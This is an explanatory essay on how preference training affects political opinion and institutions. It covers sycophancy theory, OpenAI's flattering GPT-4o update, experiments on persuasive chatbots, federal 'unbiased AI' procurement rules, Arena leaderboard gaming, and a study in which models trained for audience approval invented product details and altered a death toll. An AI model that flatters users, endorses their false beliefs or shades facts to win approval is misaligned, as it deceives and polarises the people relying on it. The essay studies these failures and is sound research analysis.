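If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and optimisation makes agreement more common. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared beliefs matter much, sycophancy should be worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as when users click a thumbs button under the answer to their own question.

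A politically balanced panel doesn't prevent this. Suppose the reference model advises giving cash to beggars in half of its answers, whoever asks. Raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user 57% of the time, which gives agreement a reward advantage of 0.28. At $\beta = 5$, the trained model advises generous-sounding users to give cash 80% of the time and sceptical ones 20% of the time. If the two kinds of user are equally common, the model still advises giving cash in half of its answers overall.

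The example follows from Shapira and colleagues' theorem that training makes a trait more common exactly when it correlates positively with $e^{\beta r}$. In symbols, let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ agrees with the view expressed in prompt $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] \;=\; \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{\beta r}\big)$$

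The left side is the change in how often the model agrees. The right side is the covariance between agreement and the exponentiated reward among the reference model's answers, divided by the mean exponentiated reward. This follows because the trained model is the reference model reweighted by $e^{\beta r}/Z(x)$. For the generous-sounding user, the formula gives a rise of 30 percentage points, from 50% to 80%.

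When optimisation is weak, whether the model becomes more or less likely to agree depends only on whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others, but when it is strong, a few exceptional answers can reverse the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 2. A model that started out agreeing half the time will agree 62% of the time after training at $\beta = 1$, but only 6% at $\beta = 5$, because stronger optimisation greatly increases the probability of the rare excellent corrections. Rare, very high-scoring flattery could similarly make the model agree more often, even if agreeing answers had a lower average reward. An auditor who compares only average rewards can therefore get the direction wrong when optimisation is strong.

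Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models trained on human comparisons favour agreement over accuracy. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one, such as whether muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the corrections a higher average score on most prompts, but gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40%.

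They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more answers made the chosen one more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest. The same model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before. One weakness is that the two sets of answers came from different instructions, so the reward models may have rewarded the encouraging style of the agreeing answers rather than the agreement itself.

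The theorem also implies a correction. When a user expresses a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that endorses it:

$$\lambda \;=\; \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among the reference model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average among its other answers. If all agreeing answers have the same reward advantage, the penalty equals that advantage. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalised model is the closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce, among all models that agree no more often than the reference model.

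They didn't train a model with the penalty, though they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy. The developer needs to detect agreement reliably, which is hard when an answer supports the user's view by selecting convenient facts. The penalty also doesn't remove any sycophancy already in the reference model. It applies only to false beliefs, so on a question like the one about begging, a developer has to decide separately whether agreeing with the user is a fault.

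### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update flattered users and, according to the company, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

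OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

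A new signal can have this effect even if the old one is unchanged. Suppose agreement scores 0.2 lower than disagreement on the main reward but 0.3 higher on users' ratings. At $\beta = 5$, training on the main reward alone would take a model that agrees half the time down to 27%. If the developer averages the two signals, agreement scores 0.05 higher than disagreement, and the same model would instead go up to 56%. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights.

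OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' response. That response was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings used in the reward, and people who reward flattery during training will probably reward it in a trial too.

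This is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report results for the same update trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Neither account reports any effect on users' political opinions.

### What agreeable chatbots do to opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested how sycophantic AI affects political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people in total, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments' designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*.

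| Experiment | People | Topics | Models | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,083 | Gun control | GPT-4o | Ordinary, agreeable, challenging, or a chat about cats and dogs |
| 2 | 1,019 | Abortion, immigration, healthcare | GPT-5 | As in experiment 1 |
| 3 | 1,183 | Polarising political issues | GPT-5, Claude, Gemini | Agreeable or challenging, each with or without facts, or the pet chat |

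Short conversations with chatbots instructed to validate the user made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, summarise the political results by saying that standard models had no effect and explicitly instructed ones shifted attitudes only some of the time. The experiments therefore show what a very sycophantic model could do, and are somewhat reassuring about ordinary ones.

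In the third experiment, one-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme people's views were, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the chat. Training a model to stop complimenting users might therefore make it less pleasant without making it less polarising. The harder task is to train it to mention evidence against the user's view.

One-sided facts can mislead even a careful person. Suppose someone is 50% confident in a belief and treats each supporting fact as twice as likely to turn up if the belief is true as if it is false. Three such facts should raise their confidence to 89%. But a chatbot that looks only for supporting facts will usually find three whether or not the belief is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study how sycophantic answers raise confidence without bringing people closer to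 the truth. *The echo chamber in your pocket*, from the United Nations University, describes a related mathematical model in which even an ideal reasoner can spiral into false confidence. These models show how the harm could arise, but they don't measure how often it does in real conversations.

Polarisation can also mean growing hostility, but the closest evidence on that concerns personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the comparison was with a model that challenged the user, so the result doesn't show that people would have been more willing to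 repair the conflict without a chatbot. It also doesn't show that sycophantic models make Democrats and Republicans dislike each other more.

### Whether real users get different answers

Princeton CITP tested for echoing in its audit of 160 ChatGPT users before the 2026 midterms. Participants told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers never passed this on to ChatGPT. Each account sent every question twice with memory on and twice with it off, because the wording of ChatGPT's answers to the same person varies somewhat even when nothing has changed.

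The preliminary result is that memory shifts answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party. If the shift is about equal for both parties, memory moves the answers that Democrats and Republicans receive 0.20 standard deviations further apart, or a little under 0.2 points on a scale from −3 to +3. A few answers changed much more. With memory off, ChatGPT gave a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy an answer that the AI judges rated neutral, but with memory on, it recommended the Democratic candidate.

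The effect was largest for questions about the news. It seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources cited. The audit may miss some personalisation, because a chatbot can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

The audit measured only the model's answers, so it is evidence that the model echoes its users, not that it changes their opinions. It also can't show whether preference training causes the echoing. A model that knows someone is a nurse may emphasise a candidate's record on hospitals because that is useful, without having learned to flatter. Personalised rewards, which some researchers propose as a remedy for pooling, would make it more important to distinguish useful tailoring from flattery.

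*AI Pandering* (2026), which had not been peer reviewed, reported much stronger echoing. Language models played users with various political outlooks and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

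The two results probably differ because the simulated users revealed their politics over several turns, and the effect was strongest for those with extreme views. The Princeton participants sent standard questions, and the only clues to their politics came from earlier chats and account details. The simulations are therefore a better guide to how a chatbot responds when a committed partisan argues with it, while the Princeton audit is a better guide to how it responds when an ordinary user asks about an election.

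### When the chatbot takes a side

A chatbot can also influence opinion by favouring the same side with every user. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used hidden instructions to create the biased versions. In one task, participants divided a city's remaining funds among four services, discussed their plan with the chatbot, and then revised it. The table shows the average change in these allocations, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot opposed their party.

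| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes were in the direction of the chatbot's bias, but only four differed significantly from the changes with the neutral model at the 5% level. In a second task, participants discussed obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Biased models again shifted participants' views, including those of some from the opposing party. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced no less than the others.

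These results suggest that a biased chatbot can persuade people across party lines. If Democrats and Republicans both used the conservative model, the Democrats would move toward the Republicans. On topics that conservatives usually support, that model barely changed Republicans' views, probably because they already agreed with it. One biased model used by everyone could therefore reduce polarisation while shifting the whole public's views to one side.

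Chatbots can also sway voters when instructed to. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports on studies in *Nature* and *Science* that used partisan chatbots. The chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten. A month later, about a third of the effect remained in the United States and half in Britain. Chatbots that weren't allowed to use facts were far less persuasive.

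Aldahoul and colleagues separated the effect of deliberate persuasion from that of a model's ordinary lean, which is the effect that matters for judging preference training. In a preregistered experiment, voters discussed a policy issue with a model, which the researchers had told to argue for one side in some of the conversations. Across both kinds of conversation, voters moved toward the model's measured position by an average of 3.5 percentage points. When the model had been told to argue for one side, attitudes shifted by more than ten points relative to ordinary conversations. In the ordinary conversations, the researchers detected no effect, and their confidence interval excluded the smallest effect they had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

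This is the strongest evidence against assuming that a left-leaning chatbot makes its users more left-wing. But it covers only single conversations, so it can't rule out a slow effect from years of use. In Fisher and colleagues' study, even the neutral model moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction on two obscure topics that liberals tend to support, so ordinary models may have more influence on topics where people have no settled view.

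Aldahoul and colleagues also found that people moved less when the model argued against their own party. If that is generally true, a chatbot told to promote left-wing positions would move Democrats left more than it moved Republicans, so a single partisan model could widen the gap between the parties even if everyone used it.

### The case that chatbots bring people together

Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, makes the contrary case by comparing chatbots to early television. In the 1950s and 1960s, a few American networks gave most people much the same news. Cable television and the internet then let people choose sources that suited their politics, and polarisation grew. If people now accept one AI summary instead of clicking through links or asking like-minded friends, they may again start from the same account of events. Kotran (2026), in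 *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, answers the question in his title with "Definitely maybe", and says a simulation by John Burn-Murdoch in the *Financial Times* prompted the idea.

Everyone who watched the evening news saw the same broadcast, whereas a chatbot can tell each person something different in private, where rivals and fact-checkers can't see it. This difference weakens the analogy, so the argument is incomplete without evidence that real conversations bring people closer together even when the chatbot is somewhat sycophantic.

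Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether talking to a chatbot polarises people. They gave 1,500 people decisions from 30 tasks, including investing, sharing money with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made their final choice either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the final choices of people who had started out leaning in opposite directions.

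The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between users by 0.22 standard deviations compared with users deciding alone. The gap narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in only one. The more sycophantic version narrowed the gap less, but it didn't leave users further apart than having no chatbot.

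The most likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot mentions things the user hadn't considered. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A sycophantic chatbot is therefore worse than a more balanced one, but not necessarily worse than thinking alone, which may be even more one-sided. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to polarise people's choices.

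Most of these tasks had little to do with party loyalty, so we can't infer much from the result about what happens when someone discusses abortion with a chatbot that remembers them. But the result is consistent with the experiments by Rathje and colleagues and by Aldahoul and colleagues, in which ordinary models showed no effect.

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues told a chatbot to argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed, and participants' confidence in the theory fell by about a fifth on average. Like the experiments with partisan chatbots, this one shows that chatbots can persuade people, which they can do with both true and false claims. Without such an instruction, a sycophantic model might never challenge a user's mistaken belief.

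*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence and echoing can occur together. A model may give most people the same moderate account by default, but support the opinions of users who already hold strong ones. On this view, the middle of the public would converge while the extremes hardened, and an average over all users might hide both changes. This is a position paper and doesn't measure either change.

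Convergence also has a drawback, which Mihm calls groupthink. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all repeat the answer of one model that is right 60% of the time, they will always agree, but the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

### Whether people choose chatbots by party

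Even if each chatbot treats all its users alike, people could sort themselves among chatbots as they do among news channels. Suppose one chatbot moves its users three points to the left and another moves its users three points to the right. If Democrats and Republicans use them equally, the gap between the parties stays the same. If 60% of each party uses the chatbot that favours its side, the gap grows by 1.2 points, and at 90% it grows by 4.8. Sorting widens the gap only if the chatbots persuade their users, and ordinary conversations in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment had no detectable effect.

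Some chatbots could attract partisans. People may expect Gab's chatbot, Arya, to be right-wing, although half of its answers in Schaul's test argued only for the left. A chatbot's reputation may therefore divide the public more sharply than its answers do. None of the experiments described here let people choose among well-known chatbots and then followed their opinions, so there is little evidence on how often people choose chatbots that match their politics or what effect this has.

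Evidence on what people want is mixed. Andrew Hall reports that Americans prefer neutral answers, but Rathje and colleagues found that people chose agreeable chatbots over challenging ones. People in those experiments also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. This may partly reconcile the two results, because someone can sincerely want neutrality and mistake agreement for it.

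This preference seems to have a limit. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend toward greater sycophancy. Users may already get about as much agreement as they like. A chatbot that agrees with everybody also gives partisans less reason to leave for a rival, which could reduce sorting.

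### Which effects come from preference training

The table separates changes in a model's answers from changes in people, and shows what caused the model to agree or take sides.

| Evidence | Sense of polarisation | Source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Echoing in answers | Rewards learned from human comparisons |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o | Echoing in answers | User ratings in the reward, with other changes |
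| Princeton CITP | Echoing in answers | Memory of past conversations |
| *AI Pandering* | Echoing in answers | Views implied during the conversation |
| Rathje and colleagues | More extreme opinions | Instructions to agree |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Distance between people's choices | Ordinary model, or instructions to agree more |
| Fisher and colleagues | Effect of one-sided answers on opinions | Instructions to take a side |
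| Aldahoul and colleagues | Effect of one-sided answers on opinions | Ordinary model (no effect), or instructions (effect) |

Only the work in the first two rows traces a model's behaviour to preference signals, and none of it measured users' opinions. The experiments that made opinions more extreme or moved them toward one side did so by instructing the model. Their results could indicate the effects of training if it produced equally sycophantic or partisan models, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that their extra-sycophantic chatbot was much more sycophantic than existing products. The claim that preference training polarises the public therefore combines two findings that nobody has yet connected in one experiment.

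A developer could connect them by training two versions of the same reference model on the same comparisons, adding a penalty for agreement to one version. It would then randomly assign volunteers to use one version or no chatbot for several weeks, with memory on, and measure their opinions and their feelings about the other party before and after. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations with the usual 80% chance of success would take about 6,300 people in each group, or about 2,300 if people's opinions before and after have a correlation of 0.8 and the researchers adjust for it. Most university researchers could not afford a study this large, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could easily run one.

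## Checking who sets the target and who can correct it

Some critics claim that preference training makes organisations that already serve people badly harder to correct. This is a stronger claim than saying that the training skews a model's answers. It appeals partly because a model that has learned from approval resembles a pandering politician, who tells each audience what it wants to hear.

The analogy between a sycophantic chatbot and a pandering politician describes sycophancy fairly, but it isn't evidence of harm to any institution. Pandering is a failure of government because the politician neglects the duties of an office, which a chatbot doesn't have. Preference training would have to do harm in some specific way. An owner or a government might control what the model aims at without being accountable to the people it affects. Companies might game a measure that buyers and researchers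 rely on. Or models might pass on their errors by changing the opinions and text that later models learn from.

### Who controls the written target

A developer's specification or constitution describes how its model should behave. It can affect training through the guidelines that raters follow and the criteria that AI judges apply. Even a small change can matter. If raters are evenly split on the begging question, and a new line in the guidelines leads a fifth of those who preferred the cash answer to choose the shelter answer instead, the split becomes 60–40. Strong optimisation can then exaggerate that split.

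An AI judge makes such a change easier to carry out and probably easier to hide. A company that wants human raters to favour one side has to tell them so, and any of them may object or talk to a journalist. With an AI judge, somebody can edit a sentence in its instructions, and every later comparison can reflect the edit.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that this control can extend to governments. Most countries can't train a leading model themselves, so their agencies buy one, and the developer's value judgments come with it. A government that loses access to computer chips knows it is being pressured, but it may never notice that its model treats some policy options as more legitimate than others. The researchers stress that this can happen when training works as the developer intended,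 so making the model follow the developer's intentions more closely would not help.

The paper also acknowledges limits to its argument. Developers revise their constitutions under political, legal and commercial pressure, and buyers can often adjust a model through its standing instructions or further training. The defaults matter most where an agency lacks the staff or the authority to change them. A group of countries could adapt an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, but they would still depend on a few chip suppliers and would have to agree on whose values to put in. The paper is conceptual and presents no new data. Developers clearly write and control these documents, but the paper doesn't identify a government decision that one of them changed.

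An owner's influence is hard to establish from a model's answers alone. Grok's answers changed as Washington's politics shifted, which would fit an instruction from its owner, but its preference for Republican candidates seems to have come from its web searches. To show that an owner ordered a change, an auditor needs the dated instructions and a comparison of the model before and after.

### What the American government has demanded

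On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under it, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires answers to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and that developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

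The order is presented as neutral, but the only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", under which it lists concepts associated with one side, such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A Stanford paper quoted in FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". If there is no agreed neutral point, the official who decides whether a model complies has considerable discretion over where to set it.

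The order is also less demanding than its title suggests. It directs officials to let companies meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts (a model's standing instructions), specifications or evaluations. It bans companies from building in partisan judgments only if they do so intentionally. On a plain reading, a company whose raters happened to lean left but received no political instructions would not break that ban, although an official might still object that the model isn't neutral. A company that openly published a partisan specification might also comply with the ban.

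The White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must request from every seller an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also request system prompts, bias test results, and details of changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Neither list mentions who the raters were or what guidelines they followed. The optional list does include any training or development outside the United States, which could be read to cover rating work abroad. An agency could therefore learn that a company used raters in Kenya without learning what the company told them to prefer.

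Hickok (2026), writing for the legal site Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo does let an agency end a contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for federal agencies, followed in March 2026 with proposed terms that banned intentional partisan judgments. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports that the terms would also have let agencies use a model for any lawful government purpose, regardless of the limits its developer preferred. The GSA pulled back from that licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

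FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that by the autumn the agency had dropped the ban on partisan judgments and asked only for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. But the government kept the right to suspend use of the models at any time and to test them for "unsolicited ideological content." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* that she didn't know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to reject companies whose content they disliked.

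The Pentagon's guidance dated 20 October is stricter. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors must respond within 15 business days to written notice that an answer may break the principles.

None of these accounts reports a measured change in any model. Schaul still found GPT-5.5 mostly one-sided in June 2026, eleven months after the order, so the order had evidently not made every leading product balanced. It may still have had an effect, because a company can sell agencies a differently configured version. To test this, researchers would need to ask the government and consumer versions the same questions before and after a contract began.

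ExecutiveGov reports that the administration told agencies to stop using Claude during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on how the military could use it. That dispute wasn't about political answers, but other companies could reasonably conclude that displeasing the government would lose them business. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) notes that Anthropic is contesting a related Pentagon decision in court. Members of the public have no comparable way to challenge the changes a company makes under such pressure, and may never learn of them.

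### Leaderboards built on votes

Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, ranks the chatbots by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to visitors' votes. It pools preferences much as a reward model does, except that it scores whole chatbots instead of single answers. The ranking influences journalists, researchers and companies, so developers have a reason to raise their chatbots' scores by any available means.

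*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions privately in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because every score includes some luck. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, a single version's score will be accurate on average, but the best of three identical versions will score about 8 points too high, and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting companies to about three private versions at a time and banning them from withdrawing scores. The ban matters more, because the limit alone would leave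 some of the inflation.

Companies also received very unequal amounts of Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google got 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. To test the data's value, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This shows that a developer can train for what Arena's visitors ask and like, but not that the model became more useful to anyone else.

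Arena's organisers had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though they had officially listed only 47 as retired. If models leave at different times, some never face the same opponents or kinds of prompts, which makes the Bradley–Terry scores less reliable. Nearly two thirds of the models that disappeared without notice were open-weight or fully open-source.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a company that competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of its models appeared less often than they expected. They disclose this, and many of their figures come from counts that others can check. In December 2024, Arena's organisers published a policy committing them to consistent sampling. Singh and colleagues thought disparities continued afterwards, but their data end in April 2025 and can't show how the site works now.

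This is the best-documented case of institutional dysfunction in the field, but preference training is only partly responsible. A company could privately test 27 versions against any benchmark and publish the best. Preference training adds a way to turn Arena votes into a better score. The votes also went into the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano, so the same public's preferences can influence both how a developer trains a model and how the field judges it. A weakness that Arena's visitors don't notice could then be missed in both training and evaluation.

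### Training models to win votes, sales and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. Two open 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, each of whom chose between two messages.

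The researchers then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked 1,024 new messages of each type for problems. The table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after the second version.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
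| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Harmful encouragement in social posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation in social posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't specify the material. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

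The paper's best-known figures are relative increases, such as the 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, where Qwen's rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The abstract also pairs some results from different models, such as Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes and Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

Most of the changes are small for samples of this size. Qwen's rise in misrepresentation, for example, amounts to about four pitches in 1,024. A rough calculation that treats the messages as independent suggests that Qwen's rise in false social posts is the only increase that, taken individually, is clearly larger than chance would produce. Llama's fall in false social posts is about two standard errors, so it is better supported than any of Llama's increases.

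El and Zou repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, sex, education, income and similar traits instead of by biography. Populist rhetoric rose again for both models and both kinds of training, by 14% to 25% in relative terms. Misrepresentation in sales also rose, though less consistently, and disinformation in campaign messages didn't change on average. The best-supported conclusion is that training for votes made campaign messages more populist, for example by adding attacks on the "radical progressive left". El and Zou count populism as a fault because it sets "us" against "them", though they accept that it can express genuine public feeling.

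Real audiences may react differently than simulated ones. People chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. But that test covered only sales, and it didn't measure whether false claims were the reason for people's choices. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites findings that simulated readers exaggerate the effect of rewriting headlines and that simulated customers voice only half as much resistance as real people who didn't buy. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish a lie. A rival candidate might also expose the lie, which their simulated elections didn't allow.

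They warn of a race to the bottom, in which every company must follow the least scrupulous one. Their experiment compared trained models with untrained ones and didn't include rivals responding to each other over time, so the race is conjecture. They did run into one barrier to it when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the company rejected the job because it involved elections. They found no similar barrier for sales or social media. The nearest case in a real product, OpenAI's GPT-4o update, involved flattery rather than false advertising.

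### When models learn from a public they have influenced

A feedback loop exists only if a model gives skewed or unusually uniform answers, people adopt some of what it writes, their changed opinions or text enter the training of later models, and those models are then more skewed than they would otherwise have been.

There is evidence for the early links. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite work by Padmakumar and He, who found less variety of ideas in models' writing than in people's. They also cite an experiment by Jakesch and others in which people who wrote with an opinionated model's help moved toward its opinion. The rise of "delve" in biomedical abstracts suggests that models' habits also reach the published text that later models learn from. But the spread of a word doesn't show that opinions spread the same way, and Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect on political attitudes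 from a single ordinary conversation.

A small calculation shows why the strength of that effect matters so much. Suppose 52% of the public prefers the shelter answer and the raters match the public. Let $L$ be the natural logarithm of the odds of that preference, here about 0.08. A model trained from a neutral start has log-odds of $\beta L$. If the public then moves a fraction $c$ of the way toward the model before developers train the next one, the new value is

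$$L_{\text{next}} = \big(1 + c(\beta - 1)\big)\,L$$

At $\beta = 5$ and $c = 0.05$, the public's lean grows by a fifth with each generation of models, so the 52% majority becomes 62% after ten generations. At $c = 0.01$ it reaches only 53%, and at $c = 0$ it stays at 52%. The calculation leaves out everything else that changes people's minds, and nobody has measured $c$ over the years between model generations.

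*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies a richer version of this problem with theorems and simulations. People's values can converge on a consensus that suits most or even all groups badly. The risk of getting stuck there is higher when people and models shape the surrounding norms together, and higher still in networks where a few people have very many connections. These results show that such lock-in is possible under the paper's assumptions. To find out whether it happens in practice, researchers would have to train successive models on data with and without earlier models' influence and compare the resulting skew.

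### What better training could and couldn't fix

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues claimed that current methods of aligning individual models "cannot resolve" risks to social and political institutions. In the March draft, they claim more cautiously that such methods can't fully address the risks on their own.

The researchers think of government as a loop in which citizens send in demands, institutions turn them into decisions, and the public responds to the results. AI can disrupt this loop even when every answer it gives is harmless. Suppose a government agency has staff to read 10,000 public comments on a proposed rule and receives a million. Each comment may be polite, accurate and faithful to the sender's view, but the agency still can't read them all. If it responds with fees or complicated forms, people with less time and money lose their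 say.

That is a convincing argument against relying on model training alone, but it has little to do with preference training in particular. The flood comes from how little effort writing now takes, and it would happen with a model trained another way. The researchers attribute three of the paper's seven risks to alignment methods: models narrow the range of ideas in public debate, reinforce users' existing beliefs, and carry developers' values into government. Better rewards could reduce the first two, though the researchers expect trade-offs with safety and consistency. To address the third, someone outside the company needs a say in the target, possibly through a publicly drafted constitution.

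They also consider the objection that societies will adapt to AI without special measures, as they did to the printing press. They reply with two reasonable but untested predictions: that institutions may now have years instead of decades to adapt, and that AI may weaken the organisations that would have to do the adapting.

### The case for a target in writing

Defenders of current practice have a good reply to the claim of entrenchment. Critics can quote a model's written specification, compare it with last year's version and propose an amendment, and a company can retrain its model within months. The habits of a court, a political party or a newsroom aren't set out in any single document and can take a generation to change. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. The federal rules on neutrality changed several times in 2026 after companies and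 campaigners objected to published drafts, which suggests that putting a demand in writing helps people contest it.

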